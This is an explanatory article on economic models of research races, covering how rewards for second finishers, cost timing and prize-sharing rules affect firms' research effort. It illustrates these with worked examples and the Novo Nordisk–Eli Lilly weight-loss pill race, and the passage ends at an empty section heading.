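# Winner-takes-all and shared rewards in research races

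## What a research race is and what the second finisher can receive

A research race is a contest in which competitors spend money and effort to be first to make the same discovery or product. For example, drug companies may race to develop a treatment, or laboratories to reach a publishable result. Economists have modelled such races mathematically for about half a century, usually assuming that the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, objected that this assumption does not fit the evidence, because patents protect inventors imperfectly and firms often profit from imitating a rival that beat them. The reward that the slower competitor can expect also affects how hard everyone works before anyone has won.

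Novo Nordisk of Denmark and Eli Lilly of the United States raced to develop a GLP-1 weight-loss pill, which imitates a hormone that curbs appetite. Novo finished first, and its Wegovy pill went on sale in the United States on 5 January 2026. Lilly's pill, Foundayo, followed in the second quarter. In the third quarter, according to finanzen.at's *Eli Lilly-Aktie vs. Novo Nordisk-Aktie* (2026), the Wegovy pill brought in 5.39 billion Danish kroner (about $791.5 million) and Foundayo $184 million. The second finisher's sales were therefore about 23% of the Wegovy pill's total sales, or about 30% of its American sales.

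The two companies disagree about their shares of new patients. BioSpace's *Novo, Lilly battle for oral GLP-1 dominance with data tit for tat* reports Lilly's claim that it has 40% of the people who have started on a pill since Foundayo's launch. Novo's chief executive puts Lilly's share at 20% and argues that Lilly's data source covers 90 to 95% of Lilly's prescriptions but only 65% of Novo's. That explains at most part of the gap, because correcting for the missing prescriptions lowers Lilly's share from 40% to about 32%, assuming new patients are missing in the same proportion.

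So Lilly got a smaller market. It might have got nothing if Novo had held a patent broad enough to keep every similar pill off the market. It might also have got more than Novo. Novo was also first with a weight-loss injection, but Lilly's later Zepbound took the top position (Mint, *Ozempic’s maker got crushed. The rebound is under way*, September 2025). At that time, the research firm Evaluate projected sales by 2032 of about $3.5 billion for Novo's pill and around $12 billion for Lilly's. Firms have to use guesses like these to decide how hard to race.

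The second finisher's fraction, written δ, is what the second to succeed receives divided by what the first receives. Both amounts are values over the whole life of the product, so one quarter's sales are only a rough guide. δ usually lies between 0 and 1. The injections suggest that it can exceed 1, and it can also fall below 0, since a rival's patent may reduce revenue that a firm already had. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) allows that those who are beaten may gain or lose, which in industry depends on how strictly the patent holder can enforce the patent.

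The contest is a race because the reward drops once one firm has finished. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out that a patent does not generally prevent imitation, but that payoffs still jump depending on who discovers first. A firm that finishes a day after the winner loses the difference between the first and second rewards as well as a day's sales.

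### Success rates and waiting times

Nobody knows beforehand when a research project will succeed. The standard models therefore give each competitor a success rate, x, which is its chance per unit of time of succeeding if it has not already done so. Over a short time dt, that chance is x·dt. A competitor raises x by spending more, so x also measures how intensely it races.

If x stays constant, the expected wait is 1/x. The reason is that a firm which has worked for a short time dt without success stands exactly where it stood at the start. Call the expected wait W. It must equal the dt just spent plus, with probability 1 − x·dt, another full W:

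W = dt + (1 − x·dt)·W, which gives W = 1/x.

A firm with a success rate of one sixth a year waits six years on average for a discovery, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. When two such firms race, their success rates add up, and the first discovery comes after three years on average. With n equal firms, each with a yearly success rate of x, the average wait is 1/(n·x) years. Loury (1979) found that adding firms makes the discovery come sooner even though each firm then works less hard.

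The constant rate is a strong assumption. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races memoryless, because what a firm has learned so far has no bearing on what it should do now. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, defends the assumption as a picture of deep ignorance, in which each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to bring success. Fudenberg and colleagues reply that no firm can then ever pull ahead, so the contest is hardly a race. In their own model, the success rate grows with experience. If two firms would both lose money if both stayed in to the end, and the laggard cannot jump ahead, an arbitrarily small head start makes the laggard drop out. The constant rate suits a search in which each attempt is independent of earlier ones much better than it suits a long engineering project.

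### Two kinds of discount

The discount rate, r, is the rate at which a payoff loses value because it comes later. At r = 0.05 a year, $100 due in one year is worth about $95 today, and $100 due in ten years about $61. Some models in which competitors learn as they go use ρ for this rate. *Distributional Competition* (2026) still uses the simplest version of a patent race, in which the winner collects a prize, discounted at a common rate r, and the losers collect nothing.

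Economists call the 0.95 in that example a discount factor and often write it as δ. Here, δ is the second finisher's fraction, which discounts the reward for rank rather than time. Say the first reward is $100, δ is 0.25, and the second firm succeeds two years after the first. The second firm receives $25, which is worth about $22.60 on the day of the first success because of the delay. The two reductions multiply, so they are easy to confuse. But interest rates and impatience change r, while patent law and prize rules change δ, so even a very patient firm gets nothing for second place if δ is zero.

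### Racing value and beaten value

A competitor's racing value, V, is what it expects to receive, net of costs, while nobody has yet succeeded. Its beaten value, L, is what it expects to receive from the moment a rival succeeds first.

Doraszelski's 2008 paper contains a worked example, given here with money in billions of dollars and time in years. The first of two firms to succeed receives about $230 million, the loser receives nothing (L is zero), and r is 0.05. Racing at rate x costs half of x squared a year. Each firm ends up racing at a rate of one sixth, which costs it about $14 million a year. An even chance at $230 million is worth $115 million. Waiting for the first discovery reduces that to about $100 million, and research costs reduce it by another $36 million, which leaves each firm with a racing value of $64 million. A firm that hears of its rival's success immediately loses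 that $64 million in expected value.

If the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, it also receives $230 million (L = $230 million). The racing value rises to $158 million, so a firm gains more than $70 million when its rival succeeds. Each firm races at a rate of only 0.073, and the expected wait for the first discovery increases from three years to almost seven.

These rates come from a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each competitor, in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own plan. In the example where the loser gets nothing, if the rival's rate is fixed at one sixth, a firm that matches it has a racing value of $64 million. Halving its own rate would cut that value to about $53 million, and raising the rate by half would cut it to about $57 million. The same is true for the rival, so neither firm changes its rate. An equilibrium is not necessarily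 the best outcome for the competitors. If both firms could commit to racing at about half that rate, each would have a racing value of about $73 million.

### Three ways to pay the loser

"The second finisher gets a quarter" doesn't specify when the second finisher gets the money, where the money comes from, or whether it has to do anything more. The models use three different arrangements, and conclusions about one do not automatically apply to another. The first reward is 100 and δ = 0.25 throughout.

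**The loser collects as soon as the rival succeeds.** The beaten firm receives 25 and does no further research, so L is 25. This fits an industry in which a product is easy to copy once somebody has shown how to make it. Doraszelski's examples work this way, and so does Reinganum's model. In her opening description, a follower is paid for succeeding second, and a firm that never succeeds gets nothing. But she then assumes that imitation is "costless and immediate", and from there on every loser in her equations is paid when somebody wins. Her finding that a larger reward for followers slows research therefore concerns followers who have no more research to do.

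**The competitors split a fixed prize.** Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, give the first finisher a share α and its rival 1 − α, where α ranges from one half to one. They interpret α as the strength of patent protection. Here δ is (1 − α)/α, so a δ of 0.25 means a split of 80 to 20, and L is 20. Stewart (1983), in *Noncooperative Oligopoly and Preemptive Innovation without Winner-Take-All*, uses an early version in which a "share parameter" divides the profits among rivals after one of them finds a valuable resource.

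When the firms share a single prize, the loser also collects at the first success, but every dollar it gets comes out of the winner's reward. In Doraszelski's second example, the loser's $230 million was paid in addition to the winner's reward, and the racing value rose from $64 million to $158 million. If a single prize of $230 million is split evenly instead, the same equations give a racing value of about $68 million, so most of the apparent benefit of treating losers well in that example came from the extra money.

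**The loser collects only if it later succeeds itself.** Lilly was in this position, since it couldn't sell Foundayo until it had finished developing it. The beaten firm must keep paying for research until it succeeds. Suppose its success rate is one sixth a year, its research costs 2 a year, and r is 0.05. The reward for succeeding is still 25, but the research costs and the delay reduce L to 10. If the research costs 5 a year, continuing isn't worthwhile, because a one-sixth chance of 25 is worth only about 4.2 a year. The firm then stops, and L becomes the value of whatever else it can do.

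*Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas, 2011) models the extreme case in which coming second carries no penalty in itself. Each of two players has its own uncertain project, which pays the same on success whatever the other player has done. The players get in each other's way only because both may want the same safe alternative.

One can always treat the third arrangement as a case of the first by giving L a single value. Doraszelski does this when he defines the loser's payoff as the expected value of all its later cash flows, including imitation costs. If the success rate is constant, this simplification is adequate for studying how hard firms work before the first success. But it hides the losing firm's decision whether to continue, which distinguishes two kinds of race.

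In a winner-takes-all race, a beaten competitor has no reason to go on. In the strict case, δ is zero. A race can also be winner-takes-all in effect, when δ is positive but too low to make continuing better than the competitor's alternative, as it was for the firm whose research cost 5 a year. In a moderate race, δ is high enough that the beaten competitor still pursues its own success.

### Two thresholds

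The size of the second reward affects behaviour at two points. The first is before anyone has succeeded, when a competitor's response to a rival's extra effort depends on whether the value of being beaten, L, is smaller or larger than the value of still being in the race, V. If L is smaller, the rival's effort is a threat and the competitor works harder. If L is larger, the competitor eases off and lets the rival do the work. The reaction threshold is the point where L equals V.

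After the first success, the losing competitor compares continuing its unfinished project with pursuing its best alternative. It abandons the project if δ is below a value called the continuation threshold. This threshold depends on how good the alternative is and, if rivals want the same one, on whether there is still room for another competitor.

A race can lie above one threshold and below the other. If the earlier firm, which spends 2 a year on research with a success rate of one sixth, has no alternative and faces an identical rival, it continues after a defeat whenever δ is above 0.12. The race is therefore moderate at δ = 0.25. But the firm's beaten value is 10 and its racing value is about 43, so it still has much to lose from defeat even though it would go on to finish the project.

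## When a rival's effort makes a firm work harder or ease off

An extra rival can make a firm spend more or less on research, depending partly on when the firm has to pay. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays once, at the start, for a success rate that it keeps until somebody wins, and it gets no money back even if a rival succeeds the next day. In Lee and Wilde's reply of the same title (1980), firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Losers receive nothing in either model, but as more rivals join the race, each firm spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's.

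### Paying once or paying until someone wins

If the first reward is 1, a firm has success rate x, and its rivals have combined success rate a, then the firm's expected reward, discounted to the start of the race at rate r, is x/(r + x + a). If r were zero, this would be the firm's chance of winning, x/(x + a). Discounting lowers the expected reward exactly as much as adding a rival with success rate r would.

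Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis, writes both models in one notation, in which research at rate x costs c(x). A firm's expected profit is then

Loury: x/(r + x + a) − c(x)

Lee and Wilde: (x − c(x))/(r + x + a)

Lee and Wilde also allow a fixed entry cost, which makes no difference here.

In Loury's formula, rivals affect a firm's expected reward but not the cost of its research. They make the firm less likely to win, which is a reason to spend less. They also give it a reason to spend more, because a slow firm can lose the prize to a rival, whereas without rivals it would lose only interest. The second effect is stronger only if the firm's own success rate, x, exceeds the interest rate, r, plus its rivals' combined success rate, a. This can't happen in a race between equals, because even one rival makes a as large as x. So each rival who joins an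 existing race between equals lowers what each firm spends.

In Lee and Wilde's formula, a rival also shortens the time for which the firm has to pay. Reinganum attributes the reversal to the expected cost now falling along with the expected reward. Vickers derives a simple rule: if we ignore the entry cost, the firm raises its success rate until the cost of a little more speed equals the prize minus the firm's racing value. Rivals lower the racing value, which widens that difference, so the firm speeds up.

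The table shows the rates for r = 0.1 a year and a cost of x²/2. The firm pays that amount once in Loury's version and every year in Lee and Wilde's.

| Number of firms | Each firm's rate, cost paid once | Expected wait (years) | Each firm's rate, cost paid until someone wins | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
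| 4 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Even in Loury's version, the first rival raises a firm's effort, from 0.40 to 0.50. A lone firm's rate of 0.40 is well above r, so the fear of being slow has the stronger effect. Loury's result applies from the third firm onward.

The two models also differ less than the table suggests. Vickers objects to calling their results opposite, because Loury's concerns a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's a yearly rate of spending. When a third firm joins Lee and Wilde's race, each firm's spending rises from 0.24 to 0.33 a year, but the race becomes so much shorter that each firm's expected total spending falls from 0.17 to 0.13. Each of Loury's firms also spends less in total when a rival joins.

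Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's also differ in how large firms become under free entry. Suppose research is inefficient on a very small scale and firms keep joining until none expects a profit. Each firm then ends up too small to get the most success per dollar in Loury's model, and too large in Lee and Wilde's.

Reinganum finds the running cost more realistic, since firms can and would stop work once a rival holds the patent. Most real projects have both kinds of cost: a company can't recover the price of a laboratory, but it can stop paying the researchers. Vickers tried to combine the two. Under some simplifying assumptions, spending on laboratories and spending on researchers either both rise or both fall as firms join, but he could not say which. The models in the rest of this section use a running cost.

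### Deriving the reaction threshold

Now suppose two firms race for a first reward of 1, and when one succeeds, the loser immediately collects L and does no further research. Because the first reward is 1, L is also the second finisher's fraction of the first reward.

Firm 1 races at rate x₁ and pays x₁²/2 a year, while firm 2 races at rate x₂. Firm 1's place in the race is an asset worth V. If the firm could sell it for V and put the money in the bank, it would earn r·V a year in interest. Staying in the race has to yield the same:

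r·V = x₁(1 − V) + x₂(L − V) − x₁²/2

The first term on the right is the chance of winning times the gain from winning. That gain is 1 − V rather than 1, because a firm that wins no longer has a place in the race. The second term is the chance that the rival wins times the resulting change in firm 1's position, which may be a loss or a gain. Solving for V gives

V = (x₁ + L·x₂ − x₁²/2)/(r + x₁ + x₂)

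To find the best x₁, compare the cost and the benefit of a little more speed. One more small unit of x₁ brings in 1 − V and costs x₁, so the firm stops where the two are equal:

x₁ = 1 − V

This is Vickers's rule again, except that V now includes the loser's reward. A firm whose expected payoff is high while the race is still on has little reason to hurry.

Next, let the rival speed up slightly. For each small unit of x₂, V changes by

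(L − V)/(r + x₁ + x₂)

Firm 1 will adjust its own rate too, but that has no first-order effect on V because x₁ was already at its best level. The denominator is positive, so whether V rises or falls depends on whether L is above or below V. If L is below V, the rival's extra effort lowers V, and firm 1 works harder because x₁ is 1 − V. If L is above V, the rival's extra effort raises V and firm 1 eases off. Doraszelski derives this result for a wider class of costs and calls the first case a preemption game and the second a waiting game.

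V depends on L and on how hard both firms work, but one can find the threshold without solving the race. It is enough to compare L, the loser's reward, with V₀, the value of the project to a firm with no rival. If L equals V₀, a rival's success merely exchanges one position worth V₀ for another, so V stays at V₀ however fast the rival works. Otherwise V lies between L and V₀, so it is above L when L is smaller than V₀ and below L when L is larger.

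Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, found the same dividing line using a different approach. They extended Lee and Wilde's model and found that the outcome depends on two forces, which they called the profit incentive and the competitive threat. As Doraszelski explains, the profit incentive corresponds to how hard a firm works if its rival does nothing, and the competitive threat to how hard it works if its rival is infinitely fast. In the present model, the profit incentive is 1 − V₀ and the competitive threat is 1 − L, since a firm whose rival is about to succeed has a racing value of almost exactly L. If the threat is larger than the incentive, the firm speeds up as its rival does.

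### A worked example

The following numbers are worked out here from the standard model, with r = 0.1 a year. They don't come from a published paper.

Take the lone firm first. Setting x₂ to zero and putting x₁ = 1 − V into the formula for V gives x² + 0.2x − 0.2 = 0. The solution is x = 0.36, and the project is worth 0.64. With two identical firms, the same steps give

1.5x² − (0.9 − L)x − 0.1 = 0

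| Loser's reward L | Each firm's rate x | Racing value V | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.9 |

One can check any row by putting its rate back into the formula for V. For L = 0.3, the more exact rate is 0.527. The top of the fraction is 0.527 + 0.158 − 0.139 = 0.546 and the bottom is 1.153, so V is 0.473. Subtracting V from 1 gives 0.527 again.

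A rival makes a firm work harder than it would alone only when the loser's reward, L, is below 0.64. Above that level, the firm eases off. Suppose firm 2 raises its rate from zero to 0.5 and then to 1, and firm 1 makes its best reply each time. If L is 0, firm 1's rate rises from 0.36 to 0.65 and then to 0.75. If L is 0.9, it falls from 0.36 to 0.21 and then to 0.17. If L is 0.64, it stays at 0.36. Effort falls steadily as L rises, with no abrupt change at 0.64.

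Even when L is high, two rival firms make the discovery sooner on average than a lone firm, because both are working on it, though each is slower than the lone firm. A lone firm needs 2.8 years on average. Two firms need 1.9 years at L = 0.9, and 2.2 years if the loser gets as much as the winner.

The figure of 0.64 is specific to this example, and greater impatience lowers it. The threshold equals the project's value to a lone firm, which is 0.47 at r = 0.3 and 0.73 at r = 0.05. In Doraszelski's example, the winner's reward is 0.23, with no currency given, and r is 0.05, so the project would be worth about 0.12 to a lone firm. His firms would therefore start easing off in response to each other once the loser received more than about 52% of the winner's reward. Lower research costs would raise the threshold by making the project worth more to a lone firm.

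### A firm with an old product to lose

Assuming identical firms simplifies the algebra, but many races are between a company that already sells something and a newcomer. The rule that effort equals the prize minus the racing value still holds. The established company's racing value is higher because it includes the profits the company keeps earning until somebody succeeds, so the company has less reason to hurry.

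*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes a 1983 article in which Reinganum showed that an established company has more reason to invest in research when a newcomer is likely to succeed. She considered an invention good enough to make the old product irrelevant. If the newcomer is unlikely to succeed, the established company gains only the difference between its new and old profits from the invention. If the newcomer is likely to succeed, the company can expect to lose its old profits anyway, so it has almost as much reason to invest as the newcomer.

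In this version of the worked example, the established company earns 0.03 a year from its old product, an income that would be worth 0.3 if it lasted for ever. With no rival, the company would work at a rate of 0.29, compared with 0.36 for a firm with no old product. If the two race and the loser gets nothing, the company works at 0.67 and the newcomer at 0.69. Having a rival more than doubles the company's effort and removes most of the difference between the two firms.

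This changes if the old product would remain a close substitute for the new one. A newcomer that wins has to share the market, while the established company keeps a monopoly if it wins. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct such cases in which the established company invests more than twice as much as the newcomer.

### Working too hard and not hard enough

The reaction threshold also determines whether the firms work too hard or not hard enough from their own point of view. Doraszelski compares each firm's rate with the rate that would maximise the two firms' combined value. He proves that the firms work harder than this when L is below V, and less hard when L is above V.

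When L is below V, each firm's extra effort makes its rival poorer. The firm doesn't bear that loss, so it puts in too much effort. When L is above V, extra effort makes the rival richer, and the firm that pays for the research doesn't collect that benefit.

In the worked example, when the loser gets nothing, each firm works at a rate of 0.70, but 0.27 would be best for the pair. When the loser gets L = 0.9, each firm works at 0.26, but 0.39 would be best. At the threshold, both rates are 0.36. In Doraszelski's example of free and instant copying, which uses a different scale, each firm also works less than would be best for both, at 0.073 rather than 0.129.

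"Best" here refers to the firms' own rewards, with the loser's reward given in addition to the winner's. The comparison leaves out what customers gain from an earlier discovery. It also doesn't show how competitors should divide a fixed prize, where a larger L reduces the winner's share.

### Reinganum's race with a reward for imitators

In Reinganum's 1982 model, any number of firms accumulate knowledge until one succeeds or until a date T, which she calls "Doomsday", when they all give up. The first to succeed, the innovator, receives P. The others immediately become imitators and receive F each, where F is at most P. Acquiring knowledge at rate x costs a firm x²/2 a year.

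A firm in this model may base its effort on the date and on how much every firm knows. In equilibrium, only the date turns out to matter, because knowledge that has not yet led to success doesn't improve a firm's chances. Reinganum was therefore able to solve the race exactly, which is rare for games of this kind. If one unit of knowledge per year gives a success rate of 1, each of n firms works at time t at the rate

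x(t) = 2(n − 1)(P − F)·P·e^(rt) / [(2n − 1)P − (P + 2(n − 1)F)·e^(m(t))]

where m(t) = (n − 1)(P − F)(e^(rt) − e^(rT))/r

Long before the deadline, m(t) is a large negative number and the term containing it almost vanishes from the formula. With two firms, that leaves a rate of about two thirds of (P − F)·e^(rt), so effort is proportional to the difference between the two rewards. At the deadline, m(t) is zero and the formula reduces to P·e^(rT). The imitator's reward drops out because a firm can no longer hope that a rival will succeed later.

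For example, if two firms have P = 1, r = 0.1 and ten years to go, each starts at a rate of 0.67 when imitators get nothing (F = 0), 0.47 when F = 0.3, and 0.08 when F = 0.9. In all three cases the rate climbs to 2.7 by the deadline. Reinganum proves that, in general, a larger reward for imitators lowers every firm's effort at every moment before the deadline, while a larger reward for the innovator raises it.

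The climb is oddly steep because, as Vickers found, Reinganum discounts research costs but not rewards. P, the innovation's value as seen from the start of the race, is the same whether success comes in the first year or the tenth. The prize's value at the time of success therefore grows at the rate r. A prize worth 1 at the start is worth 2.7 after ten years, while the price of research stays the same. Without a deadline, effort would grow without limit.

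Vickers repaired the model by discounting the prize in the same way as the costs. He left out the imitator's reward. Some of the climb remains as long as there is a deadline, since a firm that is running out of time has less and less future to protect. When he moved the deadline infinitely far away, effort became constant, and the result was identical to Lee and Wilde's. For a first reward of 1, each firm's rate is

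x = [(n − 1) − r + √((n − 1)² + 2nr + r²)]/(2n − 1)

With two firms and r = 0.1, this gives the 0.70 of the worked example.

Doraszelski makes the same correction but keeps the loser's reward, L, and the worked example uses his version. In that example, effort falls from 0.70 to 0.26 as L rises from zero to 0.9, because the loser's reward raises V, and a firm with a higher V has less to gain from ending the race. Reinganum's finding about imitators therefore does not depend on her unusual discounting.

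### Why firms still work when both rewards are equal

If imitation is free and the imitator gets as much as the innovator, it isn't obvious why any firm would do the research. Reinganum points out that if discovery were certain, there would be no equilibrium, because each firm would prefer to imitate but one of them has to make the discovery first.

Uncertainty changes this. A firm that leaves the work to its rivals may find that none of them succeeds before the deadline, and then it gets nothing. Reinganum concludes that a firm that wants to be paid has to pursue the discovery itself. When F equals P, her formula becomes

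x(t) = 2P·e^(rt)/[2 + (2n − 1)P(e^(rT) − e^(rt))/r]

This is always positive but can be very small. Two firms with ten years to go start at a rate of 0.037. With twenty years to go, they start at 0.010, because the rival is less likely to run out of time. Her explanation therefore requires a reasonably close deadline.

The repaired model has no deadline, yet each firm works at 0.23 when L is 1, because firms are impatient. A firm that knows it will collect 1 whoever succeeds has a racing value of only 0.77, because it has to wait and pay for research in the meantime. Succeeding today would bring it 0.23 more than that. If the firms became almost perfectly patient, their effort would fall almost to zero.

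Equal rewards also lead firms to work harder on a more difficult project than on an easier one for most of the time before the deadline. The rival will probably finish an easy project soon, so a firm has less reason to pay for work on it. If twice as much knowledge were needed on average in the ten-year example, each firm would initially acquire it at a rate of 0.067 a year instead of 0.037. Reinganum finds that firms put more effort into the easier project if the innovator's reward is large enough compared with the imitator's. With two firms, it is enough that the imitator gets less than about 74% of the innovator's reward.

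### When more rivals slow research down

When imitators get nothing, Reinganum agrees with Lee and Wilde that every added rival makes each firm work harder. Rewards for imitators complicate this, because the rewards are likely to depend on how many firms will share the market. She separates three effects of an added rival. It can raise or lower effort even if the rewards stay the same. It shrinks the innovator's reward, which lowers effort. It also shrinks the imitator's reward, which raises effort because losing becomes worse.

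Her example of a race in which rivals slow research assumes that everyone can copy the discovery immediately and for free. All the firms then sell an identical product that costs nothing to make, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If a monopolist's profits would be worth P, each of n firms gets 4P/(n + 1)², which is 44% of P with two firms, 25% with three and 16% with four. Combined profits also shrink as firms join, because competition lowers the price. Each additional rival therefore reduces every firm's research effort at every date.

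In the repaired model, with P = 1 and r = 0.1, adding firms delays the discovery because the market shrinks, not because firms leave the work to each other. A lone firm works at 0.36 and needs 2.8 years on average. Two firms work at 0.14 each and need 3.5 years, three need 4.1 years, and four need 4.6 years. If each firm instead received a full 1 after any success, however many firms there were, two firms would need 2.2 years, three 1.8 and four 1.6. Each would still work less hard as their number grew, but the discovery would come sooner.

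Reinganum also considers what happens in both cases as the number of firms grows without limit. With a perfect patent, a firm expects some profit however many rivals it has, so new firms keep joining and each one's effort approaches P·e^(rt). If rivals can imitate instantly, each firm's reward approaches zero as their number grows, and so does its effort. Both situations could be called "perfect competition", so people using that term could reach opposite conclusions about whether competition is good for research.

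Gilbert's survey finds the same division in the wider theoretical literature. More competition generally strengthens the incentive to do research if the inventor gets exclusive rights and weakens it if not. He warns of important exceptions. Suppose each firm has to invent a new production process for itself, and two firms that both had it would push the price down to cost. The second inventor would then earn nothing, so no sensible firm would pay to become one. The first inventor would have the process to itself even without a patent. The lack of legal protection therefore does not by itself make L large.

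### Races in which past work counts

All the results above assume the memoryless success rate, so a firm responds only to its rival's current effort. Firms react to each other quite differently when past work affects the success rate.

Vickers analyses a contest like a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both firms work hard when they are level or nearly level. Once one leads, both reduce their effort markedly, although neither stops completely, and the leader becomes very likely to win. He also studies a race to complete a fixed number of stages. Effort is again highest when the firms are close together, and also when they have few stages left.

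Gilbert describes simulations by Doraszelski, published in 2003, in which a firm's success rate depends on its accumulated research as well as its current spending. A firm that has learned a lot can cut its spending and still have a good chance of success. The firm behind it may then spend more than the leader to catch up. Depending on how quickly experience improves its chance of success, a firm may respond to a rival's greater knowledge by working harder or by easing off. Predicting a firm's reaction in a long engineering project therefore requires knowing who is ahead and by how much, as well as how L compares with V.

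The standard models also assume that the firms' luck is independent. But two laboratories trying the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. Vickers finds that as the firms' luck becomes more closely linked, fewer of them stay active, and those that remain work harder only under some conditions.

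## The split of a fixed prize that serves the competitors best

Suppose two firms race for a fixed prize worth 1 and agree beforehand how to share it. The first to succeed keeps 1 − s and immediately gives s to the other, which then stops work. The second firm's reward as a fraction of the first's, δ, is therefore s/(1 − s). Each firm still decides for itself how hard to race.

The firms together collect 1 whatever s is, so s matters to the pair only because it changes how hard they work. They work too hard if the winner takes everything and not hard enough if they split the prize evenly. The best share for the loser lies in between and equals a firm's racing value, V, which is what its place in the race was worth.

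In the worked example, where r is 0.1 a year and research at rate x costs x²/2 a year, the best share for the loser is 0.365. That leaves 0.635 for the winner, so δ is about 0.57.

### What one firm's effort does to the other

When the winner takes everything, each firm works at a rate of 0.70 and has a racing value of 0.30. If one firm slowed down to 0.60, it would lose less than 0.004, since a small change from a firm's best rate hardly affects its own value. Its rival would gain 0.022 because it would be less likely to lose the prize. The pair would be better off, but neither firm slows down because doing so would reduce its own value.

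With an even split, each firm works at a speed of only 0.15. A firm that sped up to 0.25 would lose 0.010, because the extra research would cost it more than it brought in. Its rival would gain 0.030, because it would collect its half sooner without paying anything extra. The pair would again gain overall, but neither firm has a reason to speed up on its own.

Both cases follow from the formula for how a rival's effort changes a firm's racing value. With s as the loser's reward, each small unit of extra effort by one firm changes the other's racing value by

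(s − V)/(r + x₁ + x₂)

At the rates above, this is −0.20 when s is zero and +0.38 when s is one half. It is zero when s equals V, which is the reaction threshold.

### Why the two choices then agree

To find what is best for the pair, treat the two firms as one owner with two laboratories, each working at rate x. Call the combined value W. The owner collects the whole prize whichever laboratory succeeds, so

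r·W = 2x(1 − W) − x²

The last term is the cost of both laboratories. A little more speed in either one brings in 1 − W and costs x, so the best rate is x = 1 − W. Putting this back into the equation gives r·W = x², or

x² + 0.1x − 0.1 = 0

The solution is x = 0.27, and W is 0.73.

Firms that choose separately each gain (1 − s) − V by winning, so each works at the rate x = 1 − s − V. If s equals V, this rate becomes 1 − 2V. Two equal firms split the combined value W equally, so 2V = W and the rate is 1 − W, the same rate the single owner would choose. The loser's best share is therefore half of W, or 0.365.

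At this split, the winner gets 0.635 − 0.365 = 0.27 more than the loser. This equals 1 − W, the amount by which the discovery makes the pair richer when it happens. The loser is as well off as a moment before, so the winner keeps the whole gain. Each firm therefore weighs the cost of its research against the pair's whole gain, and works exactly as hard as it would if it had no rival and were pursuing a reward of 0.635.

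For any other split, each firm's rate solves

1.5x² − (0.9 − 2s)x − 0.1(1 − s) = 0

The table shows where the prize goes. The last three columns add up to 1, apart from rounding.

| Loser's share s | Each firm's rate | Expected wait (years) | Lost through waiting | Spent on research | Left for the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
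| 0.365 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Winner-takes-all leaves the firms 17% below the best they could do together, compared with 5% for an even split. Their combined payoff is even lower than the 0.64 that a lone firm's project is worth. A second laboratory is useful because two working slowly cost less than one working fast, but the firms lose more by racing than they gain from having the second laboratory.

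Any split that gives the loser a share of 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the firms within 1% of their best joint value. An 80 to 20 split gives them about the same joint value as an even split, but the discovery comes two years sooner under the 80 to 20 split.

### How the best split changes

The loser's best share is always below one half, because the firms have to wait and pay for research, which keeps W below 1. More patient firms should split the prize more equally. The loser should get 0.40 of it at r = 0.05 and 0.25 at r = 0.5. Cheaper research also raises the loser's best share, because it raises the value of the race.

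The same rule works for more than two firms, with each loser getting the racing value. With four firms, the winner should get 0.4 and each loser 0.2. Each firm then works at a rate of 0.20, and their combined value is 0.80. If the winner took everything, each firm would work at a rate of 0.86, by Vickers's formula, and their combined value would be only 0.55. So firms lose more from letting the winner take everything when there are more of them.

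The best split is harder to achieve when firms have unequal costs. Suppose one firm pays twice as much as the other for research at any given rate. A single owner would run the cheaper laboratory at 0.30 and the more expensive one at 0.15. Separate firms will choose these rates only if each receives its own racing value when it loses, which is 0.46 for the efficient firm and 0.23 for the other. A rule based only on who finished first can't do this, because it pays every loser the same.

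At the best split between two equal firms, a firm that did no research would still expect about 0.27 from waiting for its rival to succeed. Each firm expects 0.365 by racing, so neither would stop, but an outsider with no laboratory would still want to join. The firms would therefore have to keep the list of competitors closed or make a share conditional on doing research.

### Stewart's share parameter

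Stewart asked in 1983 how the split should be chosen. The firms in his resource search, which could be companies looking for oil, are a few large rivals (oligopolists) that don't cooperate on how intensively to explore. His share parameter, σ, describes how they divide the profits when one of them succeeds.

He found that exactly one value of σ maximises the industry's expected profits, and that it always gives the losers part of the prize. At this value, firms that set their own exploration rates choose the same rate as a jointly managed cartel would.

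In the worked example, each firm's rate also falls steadily, from 0.70 to 0.15, as s rises from zero to one half, so it equals the best rate of 0.27 at only one value of s. The loser's best share can't be zero, because being in the race is worth something.

A sharing rule can replace a cartel, which is useful because research effort is hard to observe. If firms only promised each other to slow down, both would be tempted to cheat. In a winner-takes-all race, a firm whose rival kept to an effort level of 0.27 would do best by working much harder than that. With the right split, neither firm gains by departing from the joint plan, so nobody needs to monitor the laboratories, although the firms must be able to enforce the payment afterwards.

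Stewart's best value of σ is best for the industry's profits. A cartel's rate of exploration may be a poor one for its customers.

### How much of the prize the race wastes

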